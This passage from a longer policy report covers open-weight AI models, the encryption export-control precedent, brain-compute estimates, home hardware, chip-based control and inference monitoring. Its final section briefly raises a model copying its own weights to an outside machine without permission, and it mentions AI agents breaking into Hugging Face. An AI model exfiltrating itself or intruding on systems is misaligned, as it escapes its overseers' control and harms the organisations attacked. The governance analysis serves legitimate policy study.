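If everyone stopped publishing models tomorrow, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded and could improve them with further training and better software. Downloadable models would fall further behind the best closed ones, whose owners would gain power relative to everyone else. A ban imposed after someone had published a human-level system would protect the lead of companies with better systems, but it would not make human-level systems exclusive again.

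### The fight over encryption

The United States has tried before to stop useful software from spreading. Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In 1976 the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The following year an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned a society of engineers by letter that presenting such work to foreigners might break arms export laws, but the researchers presented it anyway.

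The government had more success controlling products. It classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s they could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser, using spare computers.

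In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for strong email encryption, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

The Clinton administration then tried to preserve the government's access to messages instead of limiting the spread of encryption. Its 1993 Clipper chip would have encrypted phone calls well, but the government would have held a copy of every key. Few people wanted to buy one, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip without leaving the government a working key.

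In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American companies were losing business, and online shopping needed secure payments. A court had also begun to treat source code as speech. The state had delayed everyday use of strong encryption by some years, leaving many people with weak protection, but it couldn't prevent that use.

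Supporters of open weights see the same pattern. Someone publishes a file, other countries have it too, and businesses want to use it. The comparison is fair for models that people have already downloaded. A government that tried to recall Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably do no better than the one that pursued Zimmermann.

The comparison with encryption fits the training of new models much less well. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper and run it on a home computer. A description of a trillion-parameter model isn't enough to build one, because training it takes a very large number of chips, and the best models are also expensive to run. The government had no similar hardware bottleneck to control in the 1990s.

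Encryption also mostly protects its user, so people become safer as more of them adopt it. Criminals can use it to hide, but it doesn't help them plan an attack or find a victim's weak points. A well-designed encryption program can stay secure for decades, whereas a published model falls behind within months. Delaying encryption therefore gave the government only a temporary advantage in spying, and it weakened security at home. A few months' delay could be more useful with AI if defenders use the time.

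### Should companies publish?

One argument for publishing model weights is competition, because no single company can set the price of a good model that anyone may host. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's standard fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, though better chips and competition among closed developers explain part of the drop. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights. Evidence of wider economic benefits is weaker. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute, and infers their benefits mostly from their rapid spread.

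Independence matters especially to people the large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Hospitals and government offices can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and AISI uses them for some of its safety research.

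However, most of these uses don't need the newest model. The farmers' model is small enough to run on a phone, and a rule against publishing models that can plan serious cyberattacks wouldn't affect it. The case for publishing small or older models is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing a company's best model. Such a rule would mainly take away price competition among the most capable models and users' freedom to do their most demanding work without depending on a supplier.

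The sharpest dispute over downloadable models is about security. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its systems.

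A test by Epoch AI shows how little time defenders may have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A closed model with the same ability might refuse, or its owner might notice. The makers of Firefox can't get an open model withdrawn, so they have to get fixes to users faster.

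*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that restricting closed models no longer achieves much because open ones have caught up. That seems too strong. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software during the months when only they had Mythos Preview. Attackers with GLM-5.3 can't exploit the flaws that defenders have already repaired. The delay was short but useful, and another before the next large jump would be useful too.

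Whether releasing a model does harm depends mostly on what people could already download. A model slightly worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro gives attackers almost nothing new, so banning it would deprive users of it without protecting anyone. The first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability decides for everyone, including people in countries that would have forbidden the release, so that model is the one most worth testing in advance. Yet the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly covers only closed ones so far, according to The Next Web.

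## Whether a human-level mind could run on low power

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run a model with 1.56 terabytes of weights. As long as the best models need such hardware, a government that controls chips and data centres keeps some power even over published models. People who doubt this will last often point to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptop chargers supply. They argue that a machine should be able to think at human level on as little power, and that control through data centres will fail once somebody builds one.

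### What the argument has to show

The human brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, about a fifth of the energy a resting body uses. No known law of physics limits thinking to living cells, so a machine should also be capable of human-level thought on that much power.

The human brain proves that a human-level mind can run on low power. Building a machine that does the same is harder, and the brain's existence doesn't show when anyone will manage it. Spider silk is a similar case. Spiders spin a fibre that is tougher than steel for its weight, and they do it at room temperature. Engineers have known this for decades and still can't make the same fibre cheaply in bulk.

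However, a human-level machine could be far less efficient than a brain and still escape control, as long as it ran on equipment that nobody tracks. A European wall socket can supply about 3,000 watts, 150 times what a brain uses, and a computer that drew all of it would be no more conspicuous than an electric heater. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s, which can draw more than half a megawatt.

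The amount of calculation a brain does is a better guide to how likely a low-power human-level mind is than power use. Power use alone isn't enough to judge by, since a pocket calculator uses almost no power and can't think.

### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study of how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. It grew partly out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Carlsmith's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

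Carlsmith relies mainly on a count of signals. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other. On average, a synapse passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, so the whole brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Imitating what a synapse does with one signal might take 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), so imitating the whole brain might take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

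A second method scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina. Carlsmith gives this less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain. A third method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase fewer than 10^22 bits per second. The last method, which Carlsmith only sketches, uses the amount of information that parts of the brain exchange.

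Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. These figures estimate what would be enough, and a more efficient method might need less. They are also very rough, since neuroscientists disagree, and Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures.

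Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in 2025, compares with the brain as follows:

| | Human brain | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP per second) | 10^13 to 10^17, best guess 10^15 | 10^14 with 32-bit numbers, up to 1.7 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers |
| Memory | Unknown; 100 terabytes if each of 10^14 synapses holds one byte | 32 gigabytes |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 575 watts |

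The card's speed is already within Carlsmith's range. It uses almost 30 times as much power as a brain, but any household can supply that.

Memory is the larger uncertainty. At one byte per synapse, storing a brain's contents would take about 3,000 cards. But a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would fill only about 10 gigabytes, which fits easily on one card. Synapses also do the brain's calculating, so the brain may need many of them to use one stored fact. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between one card and 3,000.

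The card must also read numbers from its memory before it can calculate with them, and it can read about 1.8 terabytes per second. If a program had to read one byte for every signal at a synapse, the brain would handle 6 to 560 times as many signals per second as the card, by Carlsmith's count. A clever program might avoid much of this reading. Still, the comparison in FLOP overstates the card's ability relative to the brain's, and Carlsmith cautions against using the estimate to judge whether a given computer could match a person.

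### Twenty years of learning

Even if one card could run a human-level system, somebody would first have to train it. People take about 20 years, or 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, to become skilled adults. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. This is about a sixteenth of the European Union's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and less than a hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26.

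In training, a gaming card might sustain about 10^14 FLOP per second. One card would then need 200 years to do as much calculation as a brain does in 20, and 200 cards would need one year. The result depends heavily on where in Carlsmith's range the truth lies:

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | 20 years of learning (FLOP) | Years on one card | Compared with legal thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
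| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 2 | Far below both |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 200 | Below both |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 20,000 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |
| 10^21 (unlikely) | 6 × 10^29 | 200 million | Far above both |

At the best guess, the cards would cost about $500,000, which a small company could afford. At 10^17, the job would need 20,000 cards for a year, and a government would have a good chance of noticing.

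These figures assume a method that nobody has. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model was far less capable than a skilled person. Compute on this scale has been available for years, but developers don't know how to use it as well as a brain does.

The example also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and repeating that search would take vastly more computing than one childhood. But the human genome, which passes on the result, holds less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. A company might need a huge data centre to discover how brains learn, and then be able to describe it in a few pages. The example therefore understates the computing needed to make the discovery, but not necessarily the computing needed to copy it.

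A developer would also have to pay for failed attempts and give the machine something to learn from. A child has a body, parents and teachers for those 20 years, and it isn't clear how much of that a machine could skip or go through faster.

### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks that large language models will never reach full human ability, and that somebody will find a different kind of AI that learns roughly as brains do and will overtake them. Byrnes expects this AI to need very little hardware, and guesses that one gaming graphics card would be about enough to run it at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Byrnes calls this a "brain in a box in a basement" in the essay's subtitle.

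The argument is based on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million units with much the same structure, which Byrnes takes as a sign that the cortex relies mostly on one general learning method. The method must be fairly simple, because its instructions fit in the genome. It must also be very general, because people whose brains evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming, science and computers. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, Byrnes concludes that an important way of learning has yet to be discovered.

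Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10^22, or 30 times less than in the learning example. One card sustaining 10^14 FLOP per second would still need about six years, but Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s are more than a hobbyist usually owns, but anyone can rent them, and no government could realistically track every group that did.

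If this is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and knowing where the large data centres are would help only slightly. Byrnes thinks it hopeless to regulate researchers who test small models and publish their methods online. There might also be little warning, because the new method would look unimpressive next to language models until it was nearly finished. Byrnes expects that going from there to AI far beyond human ability would take at most two years and 30 person-years of work. Byrnes puts the start of this process at "probably 5 to 25 years" away but admits that nobody knows.

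One reader argued in the comments that the first version of a new method is usually wasteful, so it would first work in a very large data centre. The reader expected that, more than a year before a gaming card was enough, somebody would use a bigger cluster to train a system that could do much of the work of AI research. Language models also have a simple core, which the reader thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, but making them as good as they are now took years of work.

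Another reader pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself. A brain might therefore combine perhaps twenty separate inventions, and a machine with only some of them would already be somewhat intelligent, which would give the world time to notice. A third reader replied that the steam engine also developed step by step, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might find that it didn't run until the last piece was in place.

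One reader objected that the brain's strength lies in its enormous number of connections, and quoted a chatbot's estimate that matching them would take 5,000 modern AI chips. The reader hadn't checked the figure, so it deserves little weight, but the card's limited reading speed raises the same worry.

The reply that the first versions would be wasteful seems the most convincing, but that inefficiency would give governments time to prepare rather than lasting control. The same reader imagines early versions that need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain. If better algorithms cut that requirement to a third each year, the excess would disappear in a little over six years. After that, a human-level system would run on a few cards.

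Events have weakened another part of the case, Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research tools, much like a search engine or a code editor. The essay used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple answer and still go unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026, as Williams reported, so language models are clearly more than search engines. This doesn't show that no lower-power method exists, and models that can do original research might even find one sooner.

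In July 2026 Byrnes added a note about the steady efficiency gains in training language models. To the extent that these gains are real, Byrnes argued, they come from such models' heavy use of data and compute, so they don't show how a brain-like method would develop. If so, there is also no trend from which to predict when such a method will appear. A method far more efficient than today's probably exists, but we can only guess whether one card would be enough and when anyone will find out.

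### Fitting today's models onto a home machine

Ordinary language models have been moving onto small machines without any new theory of the brain. But a model runs quickly only if the chip can reach its weights quickly, which normally means keeping them in the graphics card's own memory. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 49 gaming cards. According to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), that model, from the French company Mistral, needs a server with eight AI chips and over a terabyte of memory.

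One way to shrink a model is to store each weight less precisely, as a shopkeeper might round every price to the nearest dollar. The memory needed, in bytes, is

number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, too much for any gaming card, but only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Reducing the precision this way usually makes the model only slightly worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that going down to 4 bits lowers such a model's score on Artificial Analysis's main index by one to three points.

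Storing weights in fewer than 4 bits is riskier. Nvidia has released a model with 74 billion weights, most of them stored in about 2 bits each, so the file takes 22 gigabytes. Bartlett (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, ran it on a gaming card from 2020 and got about 90 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can read. But Bartlett's *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (2026) reports that a different model, with 27 billion weights compressed into 7.2 gigabytes, got only 12 of 47 cases right on one test, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. A single small test doesn't prove much, but it shows that a model can lose some of its ability and still run fast.

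Another way is to keep most of the model off the card. With a mixture-of-experts model, the weights that the current token doesn't need can stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (December 3, 2026) demonstrated this with a 510-gigabyte model at its original precision. The machine produced about 79 tokens per second with one active gaming card, a server processor and 468 gibibytes of ordinary memory, far more than a normal home computer has. The company was demonstrating its own product, with one user and one request. Even so, an inspector who counted only AI chips would have missed the machine.

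The largest gains have come from better small models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that Apple's most expensive laptop could run at a given time. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, while the best model's score on the index rose from 10 to 47. Most of the rise came from mixture of experts, lower precision and better training in reasoning. The scores are for the full-precision models, so the laptop versions were somewhat worse.

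By April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with 27 billion weights, had scored 46, one point below a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. Qwen3.6 takes about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on one gaming graphics card.

A small model that matches a large one on an index may not match it on every task. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) compares the same Qwen3.6 with an older Qwen model that has almost 15 times as many weights. The small model is better at some programming tasks, but the large one still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Poor software can also hold back even a card with plenty of memory, as Tom's Hardware found in *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

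### How far behind a gaming card is

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the abilities of the best models took 6 to 12 months to reach models that run on a single gaming card. For example, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model small enough for an RTX 5090 scored 53. It still trailed OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, which came out about a week after that and scored 69.

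Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real work may be somewhat longer than the tests suggest. Its 2026 figure of four months covers open-weight models of any size, most of which are too large for a gaming card. The newer evidence on home machines is less systematic and comes mainly from enthusiasts and companies that sell related products.

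Home models seem to have become more useful. Osman, whose company helps people run models on their own hardware, says that in mid-2025 no such model could work properly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In Osman's experience, the first that could needed at least four gaming graphics cards. A year later, a better one ran on a single card.

Osman also forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and today needs a server or a large workstation. Osman bases the forecast on a study of 51 open-weight models, which found that the number of weights needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 56 billion weights at 4 bits each, with some left over for the conversation. Getting from 744 billion to 56 billion takes 3.7 halvings, or about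 13 months at that rate. Osman allows 18 months and calls this conservative.

The study used older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, so the trend may not hold for long tasks that a model carries out by itself. However, the forecast is fairly cautious compared with the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found in 2025. GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026. If no model that runs on one card can do the same until late 2027, the lag will be about 20 months.

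*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* makes a shakier forecast, extending its trend of a doubling every 10.7 months to a score of about 75 by May 2027. That rate would actually give 102, which is above the index's maximum of 100. The trend therefore has to slow down soon, even if the models keep improving.

If a closed model reached human level tomorrow, people could run something similar at home within about a year if the old lag held, or in about 20 months if the lag has grown that long. Either would be much sooner than most people mean when they say that control must fail "in the end", and neither would require anything close to a brain's efficiency. But the lag is an average over tests that small models can pass, and some human-level abilities might need more knowledge than 32 gigabytes can hold.

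### Chips built like brains

Some engineers are trying to copy the brain's hardware. In an ordinary computer, memory and processor are separate, and moving numbers between them often takes more energy than the arithmetic. In a brain, synapses both store information and help process it, and a nerve cell uses much less energy when it is not firing. Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips put small amounts of memory beside many simple processors. In some designs, each part works only when a signal arrives.

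Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, simulates up to 1.15 billion nerve cells and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China presented in 2025, has over 2 billion artificial nerve cells and over 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Matching that number would take about 780 Hala Points, which would draw about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much as a brain.

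Such counts are also a poor guide to what a machine can do, because nobody knows how to make a billion artificial nerve cells think. Most of these systems run small, specialised programs. But in 2025 researchers ran a language model on Intel's Loihi 2, the chip inside Hala Point, using about half the energy of a small conventional processor. The model had 370 million weights. The DeepSeek model that Axel Labs ran on its gaming card had about 2,000 times as many.

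IBM has come closer to practical use with NorthPole, a chip that borrows the brain's layout but does ordinary arithmetic. In 2024 it ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards, which together drew 672 watts and took less than a thousandth of a second per token. The chip is fast and efficient because it keeps all the weights beside its processors, but that kind of memory takes up a lot of space, so each chip holds only 224 megabytes. Kimi K3 would need about 7,000 chips, drawing almost 300 kilowatts. For now, anyone who wants to run a large model at home is much better off with a gaming card and plenty of ordinary memory.

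A better brain-inspired chip could still weaken export controls. IBM designed its NorthPole chip for a 12-nanometre process, which doesn't need ASML's EUV machines and which Chinese factories can roughly match. If a chip like this ever ran human-level systems well, the United States and its allies would lose much of the advantage they get from controlling the most advanced factories.

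## How hardware limits what a copy can do

Model weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, and the number of copies that person can run depends on how many chips they have. The owner of a large data centre can therefore get more work out of the same weights than the owner of one eight-chip server. Whoever has most of the chips keeps this advantage even after everybody has the model.

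### From chips to workers

Let *H* be the number of chips somebody has, *k* the number it takes to load the model once, and *b* the number of tasks that one loaded model can handle at the same time. The number of tasks under way is then

*N* = (*H* / *k*) × *b*.

If each task occupies one artificial worker, *N* is also the size of the workforce. With illustrative round figures of *k* = 8 and *b* = 50, a group with 8 chips can load the model once and run 50 workers, while a firm with a million chips can load it 125,000 times and run 6.25 million.

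Figures for current models are of the same order of magnitude. Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ran Kimi K3 on 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips and had it answer 32 requests at once. OpenZeka, a Turkish AI company, fitted the same model onto eight B300 chips, which each have more memory.

| Chips | Workers if *k* = 8 and *b* = 50 | Workers with Lambda's set-up (*k* = 16, *b* = 32) |
|---|---|---|
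| 8 | 50 | 0 (too few chips to load the model) |
| 16 | 100 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 6,250 | About 2,000 |
| 1 million | 6.25 million | 2 million |

The value of *b* depends on how fast each user wants an answer. A chip that has read a weight from memory can apply it to many requests at once, but each user then waits longer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compares this to the choice between a bus, which carries each passenger cheaply but slowly, and a race car, which is fast but expensive. In one test, making answers ten times faster for each user cut a chip's total output about thirtyfold. SemiAnalysis found that a model with a trillion weights, running on an Nvidia system that links up to 72 chips, could handle about 1,203 simultaneous requests at 64 tokens per second each, but only 27 at 141 tokens per second.

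A request is also not quite equivalent to a worker. Epoch AI estimates that a person's thinking in an eight-hour day amounts to about 240,000 tokens. Lambda's server produces about 26 million tokens in 24 hours, which would match the output of 107 people. But models often need more tokens than people do for the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for an hour of human work, and at that rate the server replaces only 3 to 32 people.

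Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate that OpenAI's inference chips in 2025, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks within GPT-5's ability, with a 90% confidence range of 400,000 to 300 million. With the illustrative numbers, the formula gives 3 million for the same chips. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's gives only about 100,000. Because these estimates vary so widely, the formula is much better for comparing two chip owners than for counting either one's workers.

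A million chips is a realistic number for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference.

The chips also have to suit the model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200, runs K3 poorly, partly because nobody has written well-tuned software for running it on those chips. Someone with a stock of older chips may therefore run fewer copies than the chips' computing power suggests.

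### Better answers from the same weights

More chips can improve the quality of a model's work as well as increase the number of copies that can run. With more computing time, a reasoning model can try several approaches, check its work and correct mistakes, so its owner can get better answers without changing the weights. Researchers call this inference scaling.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that if models need more computing per task, power would move from whoever has the weights to whoever has the chips. If a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks at once. A thief who stole the weights would still have to pay for that computing. The first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace, which would give governments some time to study them. Richer users would also get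 better answers because they could pay for more computing.

Ord also offers a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference is worth about five times as much training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26. Its training compute would be below both the European and Californian thresholds, even though it performed like a model above them. In practice, many methods stop helping well before inference reaches 10,000 times the usual amount.

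Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* examines how much a model gains from reasoning for longer. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the older model that Anthropic probably built it from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, reasoning training added 6 percentage points when both models wrote equally long answers. Letting the newer model reason up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On two other tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. The comparison covers only one pair of models, both now old.

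AISI's *More compute, more capability* provides the strongest later evidence. The institute gave models a budget of 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, then 50 million. With the smaller budget, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours; with the larger one, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones did.

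Extra computation while a model is answering helps more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved scores on research mathematics by about 12 percentage points, though the test had only 12 problems. Extra tokens added almost nothing on medical questions, and nearly doubling an already large budget for software repair added 0.3 points.

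Extra computing power seems to help most when a model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. A hacker gets this feedback from the target, because an attack either works or fails, but someone who asks for advice on designing a poison usually gets none.

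Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that much of the extra computing goes into longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. On this view, the cost of AI work rises relative to human work only if models use more compute for the same task. AISI's figures partly support the objection. The token budget rose twentyfold and the length of the tasks sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work only about tripled. The distinction matters less for control, because an attacker who can't pay for the tokens can't finish the long task either way.

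Most attackers could pay for a single task. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* put the cost of renting chips to process a million tokens, input and output combined, at about $0.10. At that price, 50 million tokens would cost $5. The figure assumes a busy chip that many users share, and AISI tested other models. But even at 100 times the price, one long attempt would cost $500, which a small group could afford. A million such attempts would cost $500 million, and at that scale owning chips matters a great deal.

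Training can also build some of the benefit of extra computation into a model's weights. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, searched through possible moves, trained its network to predict the result of the search, and repeated this many times. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), a revised version of the earlier paper, reports that the final program had a playing strength of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are in the low 3,000s. Anyone who copied only the network would have had a professional-level player without running the search, but not a superhuman one. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no laboratory that had used the method successfully for language models.

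### When one copy is enough

A person who wants expert help with a weapon, or a gang that wants to break into one company's network, needs only one good model for a few hours. Ord first argued that inference scaling made open weights less dangerous, but the revised version of the paper adds that it could increase some kinds of misuse. If someone has only a few tasks and is willing to spend heavily on each, more models become good enough to do harm. In tests of two simulated cyberattacks, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the model.

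How much an economy produces depends on how many workers it has. If a project needed 10,000 years of human work, the group with 50 workers would take 200 years, while the firm with 6.25 million could in principle finish in 14 hours. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the group could not run a country's tax offices or customer service, however clever its workers were. Even OpenAI's estimated 7 million workers were well under 1% of the world's workforce. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) includes an argument that most of AI's economic value will come from automating many ordinary tasks, not from research. If so, most of the money will go to people with many chips.

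A larger workforce also helps in research, but a smaller one can still make a difference. Epoch AI puts the staff of the leading AI companies at roughly 10,000, so even 1% of OpenAI's estimated workforce of copies would outnumber them. Those copies would also need chips for their experiments, which would leave fewer for running copies. A small group might find one valuable idea but would struggle to test hundreds.

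Military strength depends on both the number of copies a state can run and how capable each one is. A state needs many copies to read every intercepted message, guide thousands of drones and check all its own networks for flaws. An enemy may need only one copy to find a flaw the defenders missed. More chips give the defenders a better chance of finding such flaws first but don't guarantee that they will.

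### Who keeps power after a leak

If OpenAI's weights leaked, the company would probably keep most of its customers, because few others could serve about a billion users. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could then offer the leaked model themselves. Much of the power that comes from scarce chips therefore belongs to cloud companies rather than to the companies that train the models.

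States keep power over how many copies run if the chips are on their territory or they control the supply. China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, some of them rented abroad, would run about 17 million AI workers by the illustrative formula if Chinese companies used them all for inference. American export controls can keep China's number of AI workers well below America's, but they can't make it small.

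Eight chips give a small group little economic or military power. But 50 skilled workers who never sleep would be a very large staff for a criminal gang and quite a large one for a research laboratory.

### Cheaper tasks and other people's chips

The most obvious weakness of this kind of control is that the same chips do more work every year. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If the whole fall came from better use of chips and continued at the same pace, the group with 8 chips would have 10,000 workers in under five years and 6.25 million in about ten. Some of the fall probably came from thinner profit margins, so it may take longer. The firm would gain equally from these improvements and keep its lead of 125,000 to one, but the group would still become dangerous if 10,000 workers were enough to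 do serious harm.

A group can also rent chips instead of owning them. SemiAnalysis gives a retail price of $3 an hour for a B300, so a thousand of them would cost about $500,000 for a week and would run 6,250 workers. A supplier can cut off a customer it distrusts, but there are many suppliers, and Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading laboratories. The American rule of November 2026 lets Chinese companies rent up to the equivalent of about 760 H100s in a data centre without a licence. By the illustrative formula, that is enough for 4,750 workers.

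Volunteers could also pool their home machines. Copies of a finished model can work on separate tasks and send back only the answers, so their chips don't have to exchange results constantly as they do during training. Ten thousand people with one gaming card each could run ten thousand copies of a small model. Pooling works less well for a model that doesn't fit on one machine. Lambda had to connect its two K3 servers with a special high-speed link because every token passes through both, and a home internet connection would be far slower.

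Many separate copies are also a poor substitute for one long attempt on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several shorter attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks such as programming, where a model has to build on its earlier steps.

### Why inference is harder to watch than training

To find a frontier training run, inspectors can look for thousands of chips working together for weeks, but inference can run on one server, in any country, among millions of harmless requests. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, a busy server with eight B300s processes 50 million tokens in about 17 minutes.

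Software can help distinguish training a model from running one. Ansari reports that programs trained on power use, network traffic and similar signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy when customers weren't trying to hide it. But knowing that a server is running a model doesn't show whether the customer is writing a novel or planning an attack. Barnett describes two ways to address this. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, which might mean examining what customers ask, or they could verify that chips run only approved models.

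Rules can at least account for longer reasoning before a company releases a model. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks. Ord suggests that regulators rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. Another option is a second, lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models that have learned to reason at length. Ord concedes that this would make the threshold less clear, when clarity is its main advantage.

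Barnett sees some hope if a model becomes dangerous only when it computes for a very long time, because running it that way may require large clusters, which governments could already be watching. Monitoring these clusters could work against someone who wants to run millions of copies as researchers, but it would probably fail against someone with a single task, because 50 million tokens cost so little.

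## Theft, and systems that copy themselves

A closed model's weights can end up outside its owner's control in two ways. Someone may steal them, or the model, if it can use computers by itself, may copy them to an outside machine without permission.

### Why the file is hard to guard

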